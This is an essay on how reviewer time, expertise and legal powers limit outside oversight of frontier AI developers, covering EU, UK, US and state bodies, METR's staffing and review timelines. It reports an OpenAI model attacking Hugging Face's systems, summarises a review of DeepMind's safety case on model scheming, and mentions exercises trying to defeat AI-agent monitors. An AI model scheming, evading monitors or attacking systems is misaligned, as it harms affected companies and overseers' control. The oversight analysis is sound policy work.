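# Reviewer time and expertise as a limit on overseeing AI developers

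## What does it mean to review an AI developer?

Reviewing an AI developer means checking, from outside the company, the claims it makes about its powerful models. A developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, or that its safeguards will hold against people who try to get around them. Governments do some of this checking. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISSI, which was called CAISI until 2026, test models. Private bodies also take part, including METR, a US non-profit that evaluates models and reviews what developers write about them. Most of this attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

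The case for outside checks starts with the fact that almost nobody except the staff who carry out a company's safety policy knows whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) includes the company's own board and many of its employees among those who don't know.

### One model, from testing to release

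Before a model exists, its developer can write a safety framework, a standing policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The policy might, for example, require tighter access controls for any model that can break into a company network unaided. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues distinguish between a compliance review, in which a reviewer checks whether the developer followed its framework, and an adequacy review, in which a reviewer checks whether the framework would keep the risk down if followed perfectly. A developer can easily pass a compliance review if its framework is weak.

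The next stage is testing, in which the developer's staff measure what the model can do and attack its safeguards, and may let outsiders do the same. By mid-2026 the US centre had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. At this stage the reviewer receives a working model, but may not receive the developer's account of it until later, if at all.

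The developer now has to argue from its results to a decision. A safety case sets out that argument in steps, with evidence for each one. For example, the main claim might be that the model adds little to the risk of a major cyberattack. A second claim, that the model fails at certain tasks, would support the first. Test results would support the second claim, along with reasons for thinking the tests were hard enough. A reviewer works down from the main claim, looking for any step that the evidence doesn't support. The readers may be the company's own managers, a government body or an outside expert. Neither California nor New York explicitly requires a safety case.

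On release day the public gets a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a "transparency report" with each new model and accepts a system card in its place. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets the developer publish at the moment of deployment, so an outside reader may not see the system card until customers are already using the model. The report may also have gaps, because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the cuts and keeps the full version for five years.

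Reviewers keep receiving submissions after a model is released. Some developers write risk reports, periodic documents that make a case for how large the severe risks from their models are, and METR has reviewed some of these. State offices receive confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, as well as incident reports when something goes badly wrong. The EU AI Office can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on particular models.

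With any of these in hand, a reviewer can read it, question the people behind it, re-run the tests and reach a judgement. How far down that list a reviewer gets depends a good deal on what the developer opens up. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence by depth:

- structural evidence, such as organisation charts and published policies, which describes how a company means to govern itself;
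- procedural evidence, such as internal reports, on how it turns those intentions into routines;
- operational evidence, such as staff interviews, on whether people follow the routines;
- technical evidence, such as code and monitoring systems.

Their "minimalist" review uses only the structural kind and takes the framework as written. In their comprehensive review, which uses all four kinds, the reviewer breaks the framework into separate controls and checks each one. A developer could describe either as a review in a press release.

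### Who may demand what

Reviewers differ greatly in what they can insist on seeing.

| Reviewer and legal basis | What it may demand | What stands behind the demand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101) | Documents; access to the model, including source code; corrective measures, up to withdrawal from the market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
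| US federal agencies (Executive Order 14409) | Nothing; participating developers give access for up to 30 days | No penalty in the order | Detailed framework final since August, still unpublished in mid-October |
| UK AISI (voluntary agreements) | Nothing; developers agree to testing | No penalty | Voluntary |
| California (SB 53) | Published framework and transparency report; internal-risk summaries, by default every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Civil penalties | In force |
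| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU has the strongest powers, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the order in which they apply. Under Article 91, the office can require documents. If those do not suffice, or if the AI Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model, with independent experts if it chooses. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or recall it, and it can make a remedy the developer offers legally binding. Article 101 provides for fines.

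WSGR Data Advisor, a bulletin from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for concerns they don't resolve. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so the office's full powers do not yet apply to every model in use.

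The American federal scheme is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials build a classified test of what models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that choose to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", early users who can include operators of critical infrastructure. That early release may come well before the public one. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

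This leaves several gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss a risk: developers may decline to join, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. The administration also left open models, whose weights anyone can download, outside the framework, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Outsiders cannot easily judge the rest because the detailed framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions*, although CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration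 had finished it by 3 August.

Sources disagree about whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that it is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The article is advocacy, but these events are a matter of record, and a developer would be foolish to ignore them. Just Security, a legal journal, reads the order more literally, arguing that the White House could not lawfully have required clearance before release without a statute. Both can be right, since export controls are a separate power. That power lets the government stop a release, but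 it does not oblige a developer to hand over the evidence a reviewer would need to judge whether stopping it was sensible.

The state laws work through disclosure. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Registration for developers opened ahead of the January deadline, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The new state office that will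 run the scheme hired its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

Both laws require a state office to review the incident reports that developers submit. The office must also provide a confidential channel for developers' regular summaries of internal risk and protect what it receives, but neither law requires it to assess the summaries. They are also exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and academics cannot assess them instead. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, but this ban can be enforced only if someone discovers the falsehood. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text of RAISE, does at least fund the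 work by requiring large developers to share the office's operating costs.

Earlier drafts of both laws required outside evaluation. Legislators removed the requirement, and developers now need only disclose how far they used outside evaluators. By contrast, CSIS describes third-party evaluation as a hard obligation in Illinois's SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 315 with two other enacted state laws.

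### Reading an argument and testing a model

People tend to use "review" for two separate jobs, examining documents (Article 91) and examining the model itself (Article 92).

Suppose a system card reports that a model failed a test of breaking into a computer network. A careful reader may notice that the developer gave the model only a few attempts, or that the test had ten tasks when fifty would have been more convincing, and can write to ask why. Finding out whether the model would have succeeded with more attempts takes a tester with access to it. But confirming the failure doesn't show that the risk is low, because a real attacker might need help with just one stage of the break-in. Judging whether the failure supports the developer's conclusion requires examining the developer's argument as well as testing the model.

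Reading and testing require different people. Reading requires a sceptical person who knows the subject and understands statistics, and it takes longer when the document is longer or makes more claims. Testing requires engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, along with computing power and secure access to the model. In some fields it also requires specialists, such as a biologist who can tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. The time needed for testing grows with the number of capabilities to test and the number of attempts at each. Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, law firms and specialist evaluators as possible reviewers, and their more ambitious version pairs a large accounting firm with an evaluation firm. That arrangement makes sense if few organisations are good at both reading and testing.

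### Reviewer bandwidth and the binding constraint

Reviewer bandwidth is how much competent checking a reviewing body can do in a given time. It depends on the number of reviewers, their expertise and the hours they have, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another.

A hypothetical testing institute employs twenty people, four of whom can judge biological risk. A developer gives it access to a model three weeks before release. At forty hours a week, the institute has 4 × 3 × 40 = 480 hours of competent checking on biology, and the other sixteen people add nothing to that figure. If a second developer sends a model in the same three weeks, the figure falls to 240 hours for each. Hiring four more biologists would restore it, but would help less with tests that must run in sequence because each result determines what to try next. Those tests are limited by the length of the window,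 which the reviewer often does not set. Under the American order it is 30 days at most, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks what happens if the time runs out before the review is done.

Low bandwidth is a reason to worry about oversight only if more bandwidth would change the result. A limit is the binding constraint if relaxing it alone would improve the result and relaxing any other limit alone would not. If a bakery's only oven is full throughout baking hours, a second baker or more flour would not produce more bread, but a second oven would. Once the bakery installs one, it may run short of bakers, so the binding constraint can change as soon as someone relaxes it.

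Besides reviewers' time and expertise, the oversight of AI developers can be limited by legal power, access to models and documents, and the state of the science. Hiring more reviewers would do little for an office that has many skilled staff but no right to see the model. It would also do little for an office with excellent staff and every legal right if nobody yet knows how to test for the danger in question. The definition of a limit is awkward to apply to AI because these factors depend on each other, so sometimes no single change helps. For example, an office that lacks both the right to demand a model and the people to test it gains little from a new law or new staff alone.

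## Who reviews AI developers, and with what expertise?

Few people review frontier models for a living. Four of the main reviewing bodies probably have about 200 technical staff between them: just over 100 at the UK AISI, perhaps 40 at CAISI in the US, perhaps 30 at the EU AI Office and 25 at METR. Many of these staff spend much of their time on research or technical standards, so fewer are checking a developer's claims on any given day. The total is rough because the four bodies publish different kinds of figures at different times.

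| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 in all (2026, before August); 71 in the safety and compliance units (July 2026) | Most of the safety unit, which has about 36 to 40 people (2026) | €46.5 million (reported September 2025, period unstated) |
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 (October 2026) | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
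| CAISSI | Fewer than about 80 (estimate, July 2026) | Unclear | About $15 million in fiscal 2026; $10 million a year as of November 2026 |
| METR | About 35 (September 2026) | 25 (November 2026) | About $71 million in new commitments over six months (August 2026) |

### The EU AI Office

Reports of how many people supervise AI models in Brussels range from 36 to more than 140. The largest figure is for the whole AI Office and comes from a written reply to a member of the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said over 40 of these people worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

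Two units in the EU's AI Office do most of the work on advanced models. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how developers manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Just before the office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units had 71 staff combined. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit, presumably the second of these, at 36 people.

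These figures are consistent. About half of the office works in the two units, and about half of those people work on safety, which leaves roughly 35 for compliance. The small difference between 36 and "over 40" could come from a few departures, or from different ways of counting contractors and vacant posts. The rest of the staff have other work, since the office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. I think 71 is a fair count of the people available for checking, and 40 is a generous count of those who could test a model.

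The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. That would bring them to about 111 people if it fills every post and nobody leaves, but hiring may fall short. In September 2025 the whole office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In 2026 Virkkunen put the number at a little over 140, so the office seems to have grown by less than half as much as planned.

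The office also has outside help. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting in the summer of 2026. Its members don't work for the office, so they probably add more expertise than reviewing time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides support, and METR has a contract to advise the office on how to assess the risk that developers lose control of their systems.

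### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the largest of the four bodies. The usually cited figures of about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, date from August 2025. By October 2026 it reported over 100 technical staff on its website and described itself as "scaling quickly". It says it has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The government has promised it another £120 million, almost two years' funding at the current rate, to test new systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

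Only part of this money pays for reviewing developers. The institute also studies how to align and control AI systems and how to make society more resilient to them, and it is giving out more than £15 million in research grants. A researcher on a two-year alignment project counts as technical staff but may not help test new models.

CAISSI is much smaller. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the centre had $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. In November, after that fiscal year had ended on 30 September, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. The centre's budget may therefore have fallen by a third when the loan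 ended, although the lower figure may leave out the loan.

The same choice explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that UK AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding, while the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $1.35 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $89 million, which is about six times an American budget of $15 million and nearly nine times one of $10 million.

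Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If UK AISI still had about 250 people, the American centre had at most about 80. Its budget suggests a lower number. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 and leave nothing for computing or contractors. The centre could have more people if some are junior or on loan from other agencies. Its staff are good, and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models and now heads the centre's AI safety work.

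### State offices

In California, developers send their SB 53 submissions to the Office of Emergency Services, an existing state agency that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The law does not require the office to hire anyone who understands frontier models. The attorney general enforces the law.

New York's new office hired its first full-time employee in September. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has long experience of reviewing companies' submissions and asking probing questions about them, which is useful for a scheme based on documents. But financial examiners would need training or outside help to recognize a weak test of a model's ability to write malware.

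Neither state's law requires its office to test models, so neither office needs the staff of a testing institute. But an office with one employee would benefit substantially from a few people who could read a risk summary critically.

### METR

METR, the main private body for comparison, told journalists that it has about 35 employees (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In November 2026, its website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff. METR is smaller than the EU's two units, but a larger share of its staff can test a model.

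METR has far more money than its size suggests. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. By comparison, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) described about $17 million due from a single round of philanthropy in 2024. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and METR then raised almost five times the combined amount. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, but a lack of money is unlikely to be what keeps METR small. The funding comes from foundations, individuals and public bodies, including UK AISI. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models.

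METR is also hiring. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes new researchers from leading doctoral programmes, contractors who became full-time engineers, and an experienced chief operating officer.

Gyges, a blogger and harsh critic of the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, argues that METR is too small to check a company with thousands of employees, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of its staff work directly on evaluations. The doubt about staffing looks exaggerated. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published an evaluation of a new Anthropic model, reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report, and the results of a three-week test it ran with Redwood Research of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The argument about size is stronger. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes'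 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six are technical, they make up about a quarter of METR's technical staff, and METR could not place as many at each of five companies without stopping its other work.

### Why reviewers are hard to hire

People who can test a frontier model can usually earn much more by helping to build one. The EU AI Office's job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. The UK AI Security Institute says in its *Expression of Interest*, an open call for technical staff, that most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $88,000 to $196,000.

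American federal pay has similar limits. Mahmood (2026) reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the ordinary federal pay scale allowed at most $195,200 in 2025, and that bonuses could raise total pay to $250,600. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies, by his figures, is more than $500,000. His brief comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and takes its company figures from the pay website Levels.fyi. Leading technical staff can earn millions. A senior engineer who leaves a company for a federal job may also have to sell shares in that company, which can cost more than the cut in salary.

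Slow hiring makes this worse in Brussels. The EU takes several months to hire someone, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. The Commission hires only EU citizens. It also faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is an unspoken political preference rather than a rule. Siddhi Pal, of the European think tank Interface, doubts that faster hiring would solve the problem, because the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many of them leave for higher salaries in the US or prefer to live in cities with more AI work, such as London and Paris.

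In the United States, low pay seems to be a bigger obstacle than slow hiring. Until 2028, agencies may skip most of the ordinary hiring procedure for technical AI jobs, and Mahmood concludes that attracting suitable candidates is the harder task. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that recruiting for government is difficult, especially for experts in testing and evaluation, who can easily earn more elsewhere (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted the centre to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

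The US Tech Force, a new federal programme that offers technologists one- or two-year posts, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month and plans cohorts of 1,000. This suggests that many technologists would consider working in government for a while on government pay, although expressing interest takes little effort and few of these people are likely to be able to evaluate a frontier model. Short terms are also a drawback for review work, because an evaluator who needs six months to learn the job may leave a year later.

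Senior posts have been especially hard to fill or keep filled. In September 2025 the EU's safety unit still had no head, and the office had not appointed its lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed in December 2024. By the end of July 2026 the office had named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. If that is the same post, it was filled about a year and a half after applications closed.

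The American centre, CAISI, lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). That would be a large loss for a centre of its size if they stopped doing technical work, although the move may not require that. UK AISI has also changed leaders. It had an interim director from September 2025 and two directors by late November 2026, both named on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

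Reviewing bodies also recruit from the companies they review and from each other. Geoffrey Irving came to UK AISI from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became UK AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The EU's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and at least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. When one institute hires from another, the total number of reviewers stays the same.

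Hiring from developers adds to the supply of reviewers and brings in people who know where a company's tests are likely to be weak. It also means reviewers often know the people they review. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

### Why UK AISI hired faster

UK AISI started in 2023 and had about 250 people two years later. The EU AI Office started in 2024 and had about half as many in September 2025, even though, unlike UK AISI, it had a law to enforce.

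Money is part of the explanation. UK AISI began with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reported for the EU office. It could also pay individuals more, because it adds a technical allowance to normal civil service pay. At the top grade, a £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the £74,605 base salary. EU pay scales leave much less room for such allowances.

The institute could also choose from more people. It advertises that it can hire nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the AI Office cannot hire American or Indian researchers. Being in London also helps, because many AI researchers there could join without moving.

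Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, credits its design. The government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. Hogarth has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it fits the complaints about slow hiring in Brussels. Another difference, according to Uuk, is that many of UK AISI's staff can concentrate on advanced models without having to run a regulatory system. That probably makes the job more attractive to some researchers.

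No one has separated the effects of these advantages. But UK AISI has hired senior people from AI companies even though its top salary is still less than half of the median that Mahmood gives for engineers at those companies. Governments therefore don't have to match company pay to build a capable team. They seem to need tolerable pay, quick hiring decisions and work that researchers want to do, and in 2025 the EU office struggled with at least pay and hiring speed.

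### Which skills are scarcest

There is little evidence on particular skills. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised eight openings, at least four of which were open calls for expressions of interest. The areas included cyber, chemical and biological risk, alignment, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The list shows what kinds of people the institute wants, but not which are hardest to find.

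When officials and researchers name a shortage, they tend to mean people who know how frontier models work from the inside. Kratsios spoke of experts in testing and evaluation. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who previously worked at DeepMind, told Transformer that regulators need people who understand how companies train and deploy models, for example to set a sensible threshold of computing power or specify what a developer must make auditable. Developers also pay the most for these skills.

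Cybersecurity looks better covered than other fields, at least in Brussels, where it is the most common technical background in the safety unit. In biology, governments already employ many of the relevant experts elsewhere. IFP expects the American centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The centre then doesn't need to hire its own specialists in every weapon, but a review may have to wait until someone at another agency has time.

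The more basic problem with alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, is that the methods are still immature, and an institute can't recruit people experienced in methods that nobody has developed yet. IFP describes testing for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately built into a model) as an open research problem, and expects that a team working on it could grow a good deal before extra people stopped being useful. In an open call, UK AISI seeks researchers to work out how to investigate misbehaviour by AI agents more than a year from now, and asks for ideas outside its present research agenda.

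Few people are likely to have had much practice at judging safety cases either. In November 2025, METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, listed safety cases about alignment as work it hoped to begin the following year.

### How many reviewers would be enough?

In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU's compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. The units had 71 in July 2026, and the posts planned for 2027 would bring them to just over half the number he proposed. Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for 160 people to supervise models by 2030.

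Uuk says the office needs more people to carry out its tasks and meet the deadlines in the AI Act. It also has to maintain a dialogue with the companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, and the office's 71 people amount to fewer than three for each. Some signatories will need little attention because their models pose little risk, but a leading developer can easily occupy more than three people. Uuk adds that developers are interested in using the code as a worldwide baseline, so weak supervision in Brussels could matter outside Europe.

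None of this shows that 200 is the right number. A firmer estimate would require knowing how many models the office expects to examine, how deeply, and how many hours each examination takes.

IFP estimated the staff the American centre would need for each task assigned to it by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary, and compared its results with bodies such as UK AISI. It concluded that the centre could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks with $26 million a year, and could do all the assigned tasks with $84 million.

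Only part of the $84 million would pay for checking models. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field, including foreign AI. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing expertise into government. The remaining $32 million or so covers computing, contractors and other staff. The estimate could be too low for support staff, since IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, while METR has about one operations employee for every four. It could be too high for test development, because many tests can be reused for years.

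Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told the July hearing that the centre would eventually need nearly $100 million a year, a figure close to IFP's. He argued mainly that the work becomes more important as models improve, and pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also supported a larger sum. OpenAI, one of the developers the centre reviews, has asked for more funding for it as well.

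Congress has so far considered much less. Obernolte's own bill would authorise $20 million a year. He proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos model showed how far AI had advanced in cyber operations.

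Some proposals address the federal pay cap, which more funding would not remove. IFP suggests employing senior researchers under existing authorities that allow higher salaries. Mahmood would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on pay and procedure, and would create a reserve of specialists who could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. The reserve would give reviewers skills that they could rarely afford full-time. But it would be hard to use for reviewing developers, because many of the best-qualified reservists would work for the company under review or a competitor.

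## How long does a review take, and how long do reviewers get?

Barrett and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of the work in a review, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six of them each spent about one day a week for three months checking one safety case, an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. That comes to roughly 78 working days, which the team rounds to four person-months (a person-month is one person's full-time work for a month).

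### Four person-months on one argument

DeepMind's safety case addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, a working knowledge of itself and its surroundings. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it lacked at least one of the two.

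The reviewers began with background reading on Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts before hearing anyone else's. About six weeks of structured analysis followed. Two members each took one branch of the argument, checked every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team also worked out ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-arguments.

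The reviewers found serious problems, including little support for the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Both were accidents in which nobody hid anything. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike crash shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight.

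The test results were also weaker than they looked. The reviewers judged that two of five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

Much of the team's time went on replacing documents it did not have. Contact with DeepMind consisted of some clarification of the main claim at the start and a chance for DeepMind to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers lacked:

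- a definition of the system, showing whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards;
- a description of "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees;
- a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, with causes and consequences;
- targets for how far to reduce each risk, and an estimate of the risk left over;
- a definition of "severe harm".

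DeepMind may have some of these internally. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They wrote their own definition of severe harm and analysis of how the model could cause it. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material before spending more time.

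Four person-months is therefore probably too high for an experienced team with a cooperative developer. Some of the six had never worked on a safety case before, and many of the doubts they later developed were already in their notes from the first reading. But the figure covers only one round of comments, without a reply from the developer, a second look, or any testing of the model. A review that included these could easily take longer, even with better documents.

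### METR's reviews

Among reviewers whose work is public, METR has reviewed the most of these arguments, usually with much better access than the others had. It publishes dates rather than staff hours, which show how long people waited for a review but give only an upper limit on the work that went into it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, has the clearest timeline of the reviews. Anthropic sent a draft on 11 February 2026, six days after it released the model. METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points and returned its first review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR returned an updated review the next day.

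That review has five authors. If all five had worked on nothing else for the first two weeks, they would have spent 50 working days, or about 2.3 person-months. The true figure is probably much lower. METR had some advantages over the DeepMind team. It had already reviewed a similar Anthropic report, had its own measurements of the model, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

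Two other reviews took at least twice as long. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was its first of this kind, and involved a questionnaire for Anthropic and an interview with an employee. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered one section of a longer report. METR took 19 days to send a list of disagreements, another 20 to send a draft, and 13 more to send two finished versions. It published them 11 days later (METR, 2026).

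| Anthropic document under review | METR began | METR published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report (Claude Opus 4.6) | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 |

These periods include time METR spent waiting for Anthropic and time Anthropic spent checking the review for confidential information. More reviewers would not have shortened either. Some of the waiting was useful, though. During the pilot, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR asked for details, which led Anthropic to look again and find that the pressure may not have been negligible.

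Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 67 and 83 days later. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), was part of a larger project with extensive access to private data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This second review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so readers waited almost four months for an outside opinion on them.

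METR's other projects show roughly how long different kinds of checking take. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. That is three person-weeks and six person-weeks, not counting any preparation or writing. The pilot of METR's Frontier Risk Report, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was much larger. It took place in February and March 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and METR published the results on 19 May. The team used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and private information from all four companies.

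METR publishes little compared with what developers produce. Between late October 2025 and early November 2026, it published five reviews of risk reports, and all the reports were Anthropic's.

### How much arrives

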